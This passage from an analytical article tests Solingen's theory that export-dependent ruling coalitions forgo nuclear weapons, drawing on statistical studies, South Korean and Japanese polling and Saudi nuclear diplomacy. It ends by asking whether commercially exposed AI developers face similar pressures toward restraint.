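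Other researchers reuse these judgments. PNNL, a laboratory of the US Department of Energy, developed a model for forecasting proliferation and tested it by "predicting" past years from the information for those years. PNNL treated Singh and Way's categories as the true answers, but a forecaster can get better at matching such categories without getting closer to what governments intended.

### Bell's test of thirty-one variables

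By the 2010s political scientists had proposed dozens of causes of nuclear proliferation. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant.

Extreme bounds analysis checks whether a result depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose one researcher finds that trade openness lowers the risk of proliferation after controlling for wealth, alliances and military disputes, while another would control for wealth, NPT membership and industrial capacity. With thirty control variables to choose from, there are 4,060 ways to pick three. The analyst tests many of these combinations to see whether the effect of openness stays negative and clearly different from zero. If the effect disappears or changes sign in many of them, the original finding depended a good deal on the choice of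 controls.

Cross-validation tests how well a model predicts. The researcher sets aside some of the cases, estimates the model from the rest and then uses it to predict the ones set aside. This catches a common problem with models that have many variables, which can fit the quirks of past cases but fail on new ones. Similarly, someone who knew the history of every existing nuclear weapons program could explain each one after the fact and still be unable to predict which country would be next.

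A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. A tree divides countries by a series of questions, such as whether a country has a nuclear-armed rival and, if so, whether it has a protector. Trees can find combinations of conditions that ordinary regression misses, for instance that openness matters only for countries with an ally.

Bell found that most of the variables did not strongly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even fewer improved predictions. Prediction is hard partly because nuclear programs are rare. In a hypothetical dataset of 7,000 country-years in which twenty programs begin, a forecaster who always predicts "no program this year" is right 99.7 percent of the time, so it is difficult for a theory to do better.

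The dataset has fewer independent decisions than rows. South Korea has separate rows for 1974 and 1975, but it had the same president, enemy and ally in both years. Kroenig lists only nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons, while Bell examines 31 variables. Six of the nine had nuclear weapons before the NPT opened for signature, leaving only India, South Africa and Pakistan in the period to which Solingen applies her theory. Programs that stopped short of a bomb add more cases, but these are the cases whose dates scholars dispute.

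Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agreed with most of Bell's criticisms. They stressed his point that a weak correlation does not prove a variable has no effect. The variable may act indirectly, or researchers may measure it badly. Threats are an example of both, because they influence nuclear decisions only through leaders' perceptions. Solingen and Malnight also objected to models that only add up the effects of separate causes. At a minimum, they wrote, researchers should include interaction terms, which let the effect of one cause depend on another. In Solingen's theory, for example, the effect of a coalition depends on the chance of a penalty.

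The causes of proliferation may also change over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, suspects this because nuclear technology has become easier to obtain, the strategic environment has shifted, and governments have built the nonproliferation regime. He adapts cross-validation to look for such changes, estimating his models from a window of years that moves forward through the nuclear age. This kind of method suits Solingen's theory better than a single average from 1945 onwards, but each window contains fewer nuclear programs than the already small total.

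### Why trade openness does not show who rules

None of Bell's 31 variables measured the political strength of coalitions that want a more open economy. Solingen and Malnight therefore argued that his results did not test her theory. In their view, trade openness is a poor substitute because it measures how much a country trades, not which groups keep its government in power. Their example is Park Chung-hee, who adopted an export strategy in 1964, when South Korea still traded very little. A researcher looking at trade alone would have missed the change until exports had grown, several years after Park had made his political future depend on them.

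They added that more trade can strengthen either side. It creates exporters, but also bankrupt manufacturers and unemployed workers who may join a nationalist movement. Each group's influence depends on the country's institutions and political contests, so the same rise in trade could bring a liberalizing coalition to power in one country and remove one from power in another.

Two invented countries show the problem.

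| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Exports | $20 billion of clothing and electronics from private firms | $20 billion of oil from a state company |
| Imports | $20 billion, mostly materials and machines for exporters | $20 billion, mostly food and arms bought by the state |
| Trade openness | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Main supporters of the government | Exporters, banks and skilled workers | The army, state employees and protected manufacturers |
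| Ruling coalition | Liberalizing | Inward-looking |

A hazard model that includes only trade openness gives the two countries the same risk of starting a program. Suppose the price of oil doubles. Country B's exports rise to $40 billion and its national income to $120 billion, while its imports stay at $20 billion. Its trade openness is then 60/120, or 50 percent. With the earlier value of b, the estimate of the country's risk falls by 18 percent. But no one in the government has changed their view of foreign markets, and the state has another $20 billion to spend, some of which could go to a nuclear program.

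The ratio also tends to be lower in large countries, where firms can find more of their customers and suppliers at home. This is partly why Japan, Brazil and Argentina looked fairly closed by this measure when they made their nuclear decisions.

Solingen and Malnight's objection is convincing, but it applies to favorable results too. If trade openness does not measure coalitions, then Singh and Way's finding that poorly integrated countries are more likely to proliferate is not good evidence for the coalition theory. Many of the measure's errors come from oil states, which have their own reasons to be rich, well armed and at odds with their neighbors, so the errors could push the result either way. If the errors were random, they would usually hide a real relationship, and finding one anyway would be encouraging.

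Solingen and Malnight rely on comparative case studies rather than measures of economic openness. They write that decisions to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s have been strongly connected, in cause and timing, with decisions to join the global economy. Argentina and Brazil fit that claim better than South Korea, Taiwan or South Africa.

### Classifying coalitions before looking at nuclear policy

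A study could have different researchers measure the ruling coalition and the nuclear decision. One group would classify the coalition in each year by applying written rules to records of tariffs, import licenses, controls on foreign currency, the share of exports that private firms sell, and the interests that finance the ruling party. A second group, which had not seen those classifications, would date the nuclear decisions. If two people working separately often disagreed about whether a government was liberalizing, the category would be too vague to test.

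The coders would still have to leave out spending on the nuclear industry, to avoid counting the same fact twice. They would also recognize famous governments, and anyone who knows enough about Brazil to describe Collor's supporters in 1990 probably knows what he did about the bomb. Finally, they would need a rule for deciding who is in charge in countries such as Pakistan and Iran, where elected politicians run the economy but the army or the supreme leader controls the nuclear program. They would have to set that rule before seeing what happened to the program, so that the outcome could not influence the coding.

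Solingen's *Mapping Internationalization* classifies ninety-eight coalitions in nineteen states, which shows that scholars can classify governments across many countries, but its period ends in 1993. Scholars could apply her rules unchanged to India in 1998, Libya in 2003 and Iran under each of its later presidents. The results would be more persuasive than classifications devised after those decisions. They would still be few, because not every coalition makes a separate decision about nuclear weapons.

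The difficulty of counting decisions is one reason Solingen and Malnight want to combine statistical work with close knowledge of each case. They mention two tests that historians can use. A theory has to pass a hoop test, but other theories may pass it too. For Solingen's theory, the test is whether a liberalizing government was in office before a country gave up its program, and Argentina and Brazil pass. A smoking-gun test requires evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as minutes showing that ministers abandoned a bomb because exporters feared losing their customers. The closest example is the pressure Brazil's economic ministry put on Congress in 1993, but that concerned inspection agreements the government had already signed.

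### Personal dictatorship as a rival explanation

Way and Weeks asked whether dictators who dominate the whole state are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons. They had an advantage that scholars of coalitions lack, because Barbara Geddes had already collected much of their evidence, for the years up to 1999, in her research on authoritarian governments. They made an index from eight questions about matters other than nuclear policy, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether access to high office depended on his favor.

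They call such governments "personalist" and argue that these dictators have more to gain from the bomb and fewer people to stop them. A strong conventional army could protect the dictator from foreign attack but could also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he limited communication among his senior officers. A bomb offers protection with less risk, because nuclear scientists cannot easily stage a coup. A personalist dictator can also shift the costs of sanctions onto his people, and he has no independent party or military council to answer to.

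In the raw figures, personalist governments spent few of their years in power pursuing nuclear weapons, but a larger share than other governments did. On Singh and Way's updated dates, the share was 7 percent for personalist governments and 2.1 percent for all others. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent, which lowers the ratio from more than three to one to two to one. Way and Weeks report that the pattern also holds across a wide range of statistical models. These percentages measure years spent pursuing a bomb, not the risk of starting, so a dictator who runs a program for twenty years counts for much more than one who gives up after two.

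Using another scholar's data still left Way and Weeks some discretion. Geddes classified Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China as single-party governments, whereas their index counts both men as personalist dictators. Their reasons are good, since few rulers have had more personal power. But both men built nuclear weapons before the NPT, so the change adds two successful programs to the cases that support the argument.

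Personalist and inward-looking rule overlap heavily. Saddam, Gaddafi and the Kims dominated their states personally and also ran closed or state-controlled economies, so their programs fit both theories. Only cases with one of the two features can separate the theories. India in 1974 had a protected economy but an elected government, and it tested a device, which favors Solingen. Argentina's military rulers are a similar case. Way and Weeks describe them as a junta with regular procedures, not as personalist dictators, yet they started a secret enrichment program, even though their economy minister was a liberalizer. Park's case favors Way and Weeks. After October 1972 he had almost unlimited power and an economy committed to exports, and he pursued nuclear weapons. But he gave way under American pressure, which a dictator who answered to nobody and had little to lose would have had less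 reason to do.

In Solingen's account, the military usually belongs to the coalition that wants the bomb, whereas in Way and Weeks's, a dictator may want the bomb because he does not trust the military. Records of who proposed a program, who controlled it and whether its money came out of the conventional forces' budget could help distinguish the two theories. Way and Weeks also criticize Solingen for not connecting a leader's economic strategy to particular political institutions. A dictator whose power rests on a few relatives and security chiefs may find it easier to live off state firms than to tolerate rich exporters. If so, personal rule would be the earlier cause and the closed economy one of its effects.

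This possibility affects which other variables a statistical model should include. Way and Weeks use an example from labor economics. A study of how education affects income should not hold occupation constant, because education raises income partly by helping people into better occupations. For the same reason, they leave alliances and past conflicts out of their main models, since personalist rule can affect both. Including such variables can make the estimated effect too large or too small.

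Whether a test of a coalition's effect on nuclear decisions should control for alliances depends on whether the alliance or the economic strategy came first. The order differs from country to country. If a liberalizing government chose its American alliance to support export growth, a model that holds alliances constant removes part of the coalition's effect. But South Korea's alliance was older than its export strategy, so a model that omitted the alliance would attribute the effects of American protection to exports.

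### Governments that never start a program

Random assignment would avoid many of these problems, but researchers cannot randomly assign ruling coalitions to countries. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* makes the same point about NPT membership. Governments that choose an open economy may differ from the rest to begin with, a problem known as selection. For example, a government with no serious enemies can more safely rely on foreign suppliers and has less use for a bomb. The peaceful setting could then cause both the trade and the decision to forgo nuclear weapons.

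A nuclear program can also reduce trade, as it did in North Korea and Iran once sanctions began. Measuring trade before a program begins only partly solves this problem, because a leader who already plans to build a bomb may first reduce his dependence on foreigners so that sanctions will hurt less.

Miller used selection to explain why nonproliferation sanctions seem to fail so often. In a 2014 article covering 1950 to 2000, he argued that American sanctions had rarely stopped programs already under way but had deterred other governments from starting them. After Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security could see what they would lose by starting a program. Most of those that went ahead had little American trade or security support to lose.

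Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons. Six depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other four start programs, Washington imposes sanctions on all of them, and one gives up. If we count only the cases where Washington imposed sanctions, the success rate is one in four. If we include the governments that never started, it is seven in ten. But while historians can count the four programs, they have to infer the six decisions not to start one.

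Miller's findings support one part of Solingen's argument more than the other. If dependence started to deter programs once sanctions became credible, then the prospect of losing something abroad does matter, as market linkage implies. But a government whose domestic politics gave it little reason to value nuclear weapons should have held back even before sanctions were credible. Miller's measure of dependence also combines economic and security ties to the United States, so it cannot show whether leaders feared for their exporters or for their defenses. Countries that exported mainly to Europe or Japan and had no American protection would be more informative, if enough of them had been capable of building a bomb.

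Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) also questioned the common fear that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. Reactors give a country trained engineers and some of the technology it would need. They also draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and leave the country dependent on imported fuel and parts, which suppliers can withhold if they discover a weapons program. Taiwan was in this position in the 1980s. Kroenig's finding that foreign help makes a bomb more likely concerns other imports, such as enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs. A country with these can make its own fissile material, so its suppliers lose much of their leverage.

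## South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia since 2022: surveys and government conduct

Pollsters can ask people whether they would still want nuclear weapons if it meant losing trade, whereas historians can only infer why a government never started a nuclear program. South Korea is a good place to ask because it depends on exports, could build a bomb and has a public that says it wants one. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 1,500 South Koreans in December 2021, 71 percent favored developing nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2022). Asked to choose between their own arsenal and American weapons stationed in the country, 67 percent chose their own and 9 percent chose the American weapons.

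### How the prospect of sanctions changes the answers

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul, has asked about nuclear weapons in its surveys since 2010. In its February 2026 survey of 1,000 people, reported in *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), a record 80 percent supported the statement that "South Korea should develop nuclear weapons". Support fell to 63 percent when a second question added that a program "could lead to international sanctions". *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang, 2025) gives the figures for earlier years.

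| Year | Support, no cost mentioned (%) | Support, sanctions mentioned (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 6.6 |
| 2023 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 9.2 |
| 2025 | 76.2 | 68.1 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 80.0 | 63.0 | 17.0 |

The fall in support when sanctions are mentioned doubled in 2026, but the 2025 and 2026 polls are not quite comparable. Supporters and opponents add up to 100 percent in 2025, while some people gave neither answer in 2026. Mentioning sanctions raised opposition by 8.1 points in 2025 and 13.1 points in 2026, a smaller but still clear increase in the effect.

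Other consequences reduced support more. In 2026 support dropped to 52.2 percent when the question mentioned a possible withdrawal of American troops, and to 54.1 percent when it mentioned nuclear facilities and tests on South Korean soil. This fits poorly with Solingen's theory, since the average South Korean seems to worry more about losing protection than about losing trade. Lee and Kang suggest that tangible consequences affect opinion more than vague ones. South Koreans are familiar with American bases, but the sanctions question did not specify what their households would lose.

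According to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*, researchers at Seoul National University asked 1,785 people to imagine that sanctions cut personal incomes by 25 percent, a figure based on Pakistan's experience. If the loss lasted six months, 57.8 percent still supported nuclear armament. Support fell to 47.7 percent for a loss lasting six years, and to 37 percent for a permanent one. Sanctions on India faded within months of its 1998 tests, so South Koreans who expect the same treatment have less reason to be deterred by sanctions.

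An experiment from December 2020 gives better evidence of cause and effect because it randomly assigned respondents to read about different consequences of building a bomb. Among people told there would be no harmful consequences, 73.4 percent supported building one. Support was 25.1 points lower among those who read about sanctions on the scale of the 1997 financial crisis, 19.4 points lower among those who read about deaths from a preventive attack, and 29.6 points lower among those who read about both. The prospect of economic loss therefore reduced support, as Solingen's mechanism requires, but close to half of those who read about sanctions still wanted the bomb.

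The Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state-funded research institute, found a drop of similar size when it interviewed about 1,000 people face to face in 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* reports that support fell from about 60 percent to 36 or 37 percent after interviewers raised six possible consequences, including sanctions and the end of the American alliance. KINU asked whether nuclear weapons were still necessary despite these consequences, a more demanding question than Asan's. In the same survey, 49.5 percent preferred having American troops in the country and 33.8 percent preferred having nuclear weapons.

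### Which South Koreans want the bomb

A theory about ruling coalitions predicts what a government's own supporters want, so national averages are a poor test of it and results by party are more useful. In Gallup Korea's poll of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, nuclear armament had the support of 78 percent of those who back the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent of those who back the governing Democratic Party (Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). The conservatives are traditionally closer to big business and more enthusiastic about free trade with the United States, so on Solingen's argument their voters should be less willing to support nuclear weapons. Those voters are also more hostile to North Korea, which probably explains their stronger support better than their economic views do.

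Many South Koreans may not connect nuclear policy with trade. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) found that 68 percent would support a nuclear program if North Korea's continued, and that a majority also endorsed free trade.

Support for nuclear weapons also varies with age. In CSIS's *Why Young South Koreans Are Cooling on the Bomb*, the political scientist James Kim reports that support in a 2022 survey was 80.3 percent among people over 60 and 53.1 percent among those in their twenties. He also finds that younger people are more likely to change their minds when a question mentions isolation and sanctions. Kim attributes this to growing up in a rich country with close ties to the rest of the world, where a bomb looks like a step towards North Korea's position. His explanation is consistent with Solingen's theory, but also with a theory based on norms, because he writes more about reputation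 and identity than about jobs. Young people also consider war less likely than older people do.

Polls also count against the simplest version of the alliance explanation, which predicts that South Koreans who trust American protection will be less likely to support a bomb. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, analyzed a 2023 poll in which about 90 percent of South Koreans expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. Trust in American protection was not associated with lower support for a bomb, but support was higher among people who expected American power to decline or relations with the North to get worse. In Asan's polls, the share confident that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by ten points between 2025 and 2026, to 59.1 percent, yet support for a South Korean bomb rose too. Fear of being abandoned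 in the long term is still a security motive, but submarine visits and new communiqués can do little to reduce it.

### What the elites fear

In early 2024, Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) surveyed people closer to the decision, including officials, legislators, scholars and business leaders. Only 34 percent wanted South Korea to acquire nuclear weapons, and 13 percent were unsure (Cha 2026, *Breaking Bad*). Opponents were mainly concerned about international condemnation, damage to the country's reputation, and sanctions, which worried them more than harm to the American alliance.

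That ranking is the best support for Solingen's argument in any of the surveys, but the category combines lost exports with condemnation and lost reputation, so the ranking does not measure concern about exports alone. The sample is also small. Cha sent the survey to more than 1,000 people, but according to NK News, 175 responded.

Fifty-one percent of the opponents said they would change their minds if the American commitment failed, for instance if a president withdrew the ground troops. Together with the existing supporters, they would make up roughly 61 percent. So many people who oppose the bomb for fear of condemnation and sanctions would accept both if they lost American protection.

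Cha and his colleague Kristi Govella repeated the survey in 2025 and included Japan. According to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), 75 percent of the South Korean elites and nearly 80 percent of the Japanese opposed acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. Support in either country could rise quickly if the other acquired them first, possibly by more than it would after a cut in American troops. As Solingen expected, North Korea's bomb did not lead other countries to build their own. A bomb built by a friendly democracy might be more likely to do so, partly because it would show whether the world punishes an exporter with many allies.

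### Seoul asks for enrichment and submarines

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, broke a taboo in January 2023 by saying that South Korea could build nuclear weapons quickly if the threat from the North grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a joint group to consult on nuclear planning and restated South Korea's commitment to the NPT. Cha notes that Washington had wanted that commitment in writing. The exchange fits alliance theory, since Yoon got reassurance in return for promising not to build nuclear weapons.

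Yoon also gave an economic reason, saying in a February 2024 television interview that a nuclear program would bring sanctions like North Korea's and seriously damage the economy. Lee Jae Myung, the progressive who won the presidency in June 2025, made much the same argument to foreign reporters that December. Presidents from opposing parties have therefore cited the economic harm that Solingen's theory relies on, which no surviving record shows Park Chung-hee's advisers doing. But public statements are weaker evidence than meeting minutes, because sanctions are a convenient reason to give when most voters want a bomb and the president has already promised Washington not to build one.

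South Korea's business federations lobby vocally on tariffs but have said little in public about nuclear weapons. Analysts have instead described the economic consequences of acquiring them. *Drivers and Constraints of Nuclear Proliferation*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, predicts immediate sanctions and near-certain expulsion from the international nuclear market if South Korea leaves the NPT. The country gets about 30 percent of its electricity from reactors that run on imported enriched uranium, and it also exports reactors.

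Lee's government has meanwhile asked for technology that would bring it closer to being able to build a nuclear weapon. Under an agreement with the United States that runs until 2035, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. At a summit in October 2025, Lee asked President Trump for fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, and Trump announced the next day that he had approved the submarines. In a joint statement in November, the United States also supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The Star reports that American officials came to Seoul in June 2026 for further talks on nuclear cooperation.

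A country with its own enrichment plant could make material for a weapon much sooner than one without. But enriching uranium or building nuclear-powered submarines does not mean a country has decided to build a bomb. The NPT allows enrichment under inspection, and submarines can run on uranium well below weapons grade.

The November statement also confirmed a 15 percent American tariff on most South Korean goods, instead of the threatened 25 percent, and a South Korean promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. In the 1970s Washington used South Korea's dependence to make Park give up a reprocessing plant, but in 2025 an American president who wanted investment and shipbuilding supported the same kind of technology for South Korea. The effect of market linkage depends on what the country with the large market asks for, which may not be nuclear restraint.

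### Tokyo argues over the third principle

Japan's debate has mostly been about American weapons. A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, former prime minister Abe Shinzo suggested discussing an arrangement like NATO's, in which allies host American nuclear bombs. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio, whose constituency was in Hiroshima, rejected the idea, citing the three non-nuclear principles that Sato had announced in 1967.

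Takaichi Sanae, who became prime minister in October 2025, has been less definite. In November she told parliament she could not yet say whether a revised national security strategy, planned for the end of 2026, would keep all three non-nuclear principles. She had earlier questioned the third, which bars nuclear weapons from entering the country. Dropping it would let American ships carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. This would tie Japan more closely to the United States without giving it a bomb of its own, so it would still count as nuclear restraint.

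In December 2025 a security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. The government responded that its policy had not changed. In Foreign Affairs, Cha and Govella describe widespread public criticism of the remark, although former defense minister Kono Taro argued that Japan should not avoid a broader debate. Govella puts public opposition to a Japanese bomb at around 80 percent, whereas most South Koreans want their country to have one, though both countries depend on trade and are close to North Korea. The atomic bombings of 1945 explain this difference better than trade does.

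Japanese ministers usually defend restraint by citing the non-nuclear principles, the NPT and the country's laws. Analysts make the economic argument more often. APLN's *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* concludes that the costs of a bomb would probably exceed the benefits unless the security treaty with the United States collapsed, and that Japan would need American approval in any case. Japanese elites who favored a bomb in the CSIS survey were also concerned mainly with the long-term American commitment, while their South Korean counterparts wanted a bomb to deal with North Korea.

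Japan has also recently come under economic pressure over its security policy. After Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force, China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and, in January 2026, restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Takaichi did not withdraw the remark, and her party won a large majority in February. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons, and a boycott by one rival is much milder than sanctions from every major market. Still, the episode suggests that voters in an export economy may rally behind a leader under economic pressure, which Solingen expected mainly in closed economies.

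### Saudi Arabia: opening the economy and keeping the option

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the Vision 2030 program in 2016 to reduce Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil. He has sold shares in the state oil company, opened the country to tourists and courted foreign investors. In March 2018 he told the American network CBS that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. He repeated the point on Fox News in September 2023.

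According to Solingen's theory, a ruler who wants foreign capital should be wary of making such a threat, but investors hardly seemed to notice. The prince toured the United States in the weeks after the CBS interview and met the heads of its largest companies. Many such executives stayed away from his investment conference that October, but that was because Saudi agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and a good number returned within a year. A conditional threat is much less alarming than an actual program, so this is weak evidence of how markets would treat a Saudi bomb.

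Saudi Arabia's threat to get a bomb if Iran does fits the exception in *Nuclear Logics* for governments whose inward-looking neighbor is seeking the bomb. The threat may also be a bluff meant to make Washington work harder against Iran, and nobody can test that unless Iran builds a bomb.

Saudi Arabia's position on enrichment is more revealing because it has delayed the kingdom's access to American reactors. The kingdom has wanted these reactors since the Obama administration, but American law requires a cooperation agreement first. The neighboring United Arab Emirates got one in 2009 by renouncing enrichment and reprocessing, and four South Korean reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The Saudis would not make the same promise, and their talks went on for more than a decade. In January 2025 the energy minister said that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. Riyadh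 accepted years of delay to keep its nuclear options open, which counts against Solingen's claim that liberalizing governments see little benefit in nuclear ambiguity. The Emirates, another oil monarchy that is opening to the world and also faces Iran, behaved as she would predict.

Saudi Arabia may benefit from having waited. During the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments declared that they had completed negotiations on the nuclear cooperation agreement. An administration report to Congress, which became public in February 2026, listed enrichment among the possible areas of cooperation and indicated that Saudi Arabia would not have to accept the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. Once the president submits such an agreement, Congress has about ninety days in session to block it, and in practice needs a majority large enough to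 override a veto. At the end of 2024, Saudi Arabia did give up an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which had spared it most inspections.

On the same visit the prince promised to raise Saudi investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion and signed a defense agreement. As with South Korea, the investment pledges and the nuclear concessions came out of the same meetings. Two months earlier he had also signed a mutual defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan, so he may be seeking both a way to build a Saudi bomb and an alternative to having one.

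It is debatable whether Mohammed bin Salman leads a liberalizing coalition. He relies mainly on a state investment fund and oil income, foreign investment has stayed well below his targets, and Saudi Arabia has few private exporters who could object to his nuclear policy. Way and Weeks would probably classify him as a personalist ruler. But Solingen counted the Gulf monarchies as liberalizing in 1994, and a nuclear policy that doesn't fit her theory is not a good reason to reclassify Saudi Arabia.

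### Tariffs and weaker American commitments

In her 2017 article for East Asia Forum, Solingen argued that the United States had restrained East Asia by protecting its allies and by supporting the open economy in which they grew rich. She called Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders that November an "epochal abdication" of the economic role, and asked whether the region's restraint could survive it. She also repeated her warning that the benefits of openness must reach more people.

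The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much the incentive to forgo the bomb would have to weaken before a government changed its mind. The government with 70 percent outward-looking support forwent the bomb when it faced an even chance of losing 10 units of trade. If tariffs reduce the amount it could lose, it still forgoes the bomb until that amount falls to about 5 units. A 15 percent tariff makes exports less profitable, but it reduces the value of foreign markets to a country like South Korea by far less than half. The government would also change its mind if 10 units were still at stake but the chance of punishment fell below about 26 percent.

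Washington's willingness to punish an ally was in doubt before the tariffs. *Liberal norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025) argues that threatening a fellow democracy contradicts America's claim to lead a community of liberal states and makes other allies hedge. Sanctions on South Korea would also hurt American firms that buy its memory chips and ships. A president who thinks allies should pay for their own defense might choose not to punish South Korea, and the fear that Yoon and Lee expressed would then have much less basis.

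Tariffs have so far made South Korea more dependent on the United States in one respect. The $350 billion it promised to invest there will put factories and shipyards under American law, which gives a future president more to threaten. Asan found that a record 74.7 percent of South Koreans considered the United States their most important economic partner in 2026, while the share who considered it the most important country for their security fell from 74.4 to 64 percent.

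Trump then unilaterally curtailed joint exercises with South Korea in the summer of 2026. *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (Goddard 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that treats the August poll as a sign of worry about American guarantees. Gallup's 65 percent is lower than Asan's 80 percent from February, but the two organizations word their questions differently, so the figures cannot show whether the cut in exercises changed public opinion.

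Solingen's fear has come true only in part. The world economy has become less open, but neither South Korea nor Japan has started a nuclear weapons program. Both responded to the tariffs by paying to keep their place in the American market, as one would expect of governments committed to exports. South Korea has also moved closer to the technology for a bomb, though North Korea's growing arsenal and doubts about Trump would have pushed it that way even without a tariff. Access to the American market and the American security guarantee have weakened together, so Solingen's explanation and the realists' both fit what has happened. Cha asked South Korean elites what they would do if American troops left. Asking what they would do if the troops stayed but the American market closed would help separate the two explanations.

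## Whether commercially exposed AI developers face similar pressures

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI models and sell access to them around the world. Like export economies, these companies depend on customers, investors, suppliers and foreign markets that could withdraw. If Solingen's argument applied to them, the companies with more of this commercial exposure would be more willing to hold back a dangerous model.

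Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology, but for other purposes. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) sorted 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about the domestic politics of states that gave up the bomb. Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws his lessons from norms, communities of experts and accidents. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) comes closer, as it discusses technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt, including most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered. It attributes restraint to many causes, such as cost, infighting and treaty commitments, but gives exporters no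 special role. Applying Solingen's argument to companies is therefore this reference's own inference, as are any parallels with nuclear history below that are not attributed to a named author.

Timing is a problem for applying Solingen's argument to AI developers. She left out the first five nuclear powers, and the leading AI developers are in some ways more like those five than like her fence-sitters, because they are making their decisions before most of the penalties exist.

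### Who keeps an AI company's leaders in place

An AI company's chief executive depends on a coalition that includes a board that will keep him, investors who will pay for the next set of computers, skilled staff, customers, and a government that lets the company operate. Such a coalition was unusually visible at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff and investors, who stood to gain financially from its growth.

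Staff can also push for restraint. According to the Hudson Institute, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, in 2018 after employees protested against military use of the technology.

Investors have so far worried more about returns than about safety. Chatham House (2026) reports that they increasingly question the high spending on AI infrastructure and fear a bubble. If they stopped paying, training would slow, but careful developers would lose funding along with careless ones.

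Governments do not always ask for caution either. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over safety limits in its contract, and the Hudson Institute says it is legally unresolved whether such a limit can count as a threat to national security. An AI developer can lose a large government customer by insisting on restraint, whereas Washington used South Korea's dependence to demand it.

The American government also ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend non-US persons' access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, after officials raised national security concerns, according to The Spectator Australia's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026). This comes close to the market linkage in Solingen's argument, because the company lost customers over what its models could do. But the order left the American market open. A developer that expects more such orders might still build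 the next model but rely more on American buyers and the American government.

### What carelessness costs a company

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019) gives the standard account of why an AI developer would be careful. The three, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make a company invest in safety even if it cared only about profit, which they did not believe of real companies but assumed as a worst case. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators can impose fines or burdensome rules. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by cutting safety. The paper suggests this is most likely because these three pressures already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

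They expected pressure from buyers, regulation and liability to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, just as passengers cannot check an aircraft's software, and the developer may not understand its own model well enough to know how risky it is. Regulators have the same difficulty, and companies can avoid them by moving to another country. The threat of damages is a poor deterrent for the largest accidents because a company cannot pay more than it has.

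The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. In 2018, for example, more than 8,000 Volkswagens were recalled over a possible brake fault that put pedestrians at risk as well as the people in the cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that companies have less reason to prevent harm from AI when it is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

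In Solingen's account, the penalty for a nuclear program hurts the government's own exporters, who can then press it to stop. An important difference is that an AI agent can harm people who aren't the developer's customers. If it damages their computers, they have no business to withdraw. They can sue or complain to a regulator, but whether the developer loses much as a result depends on the law.

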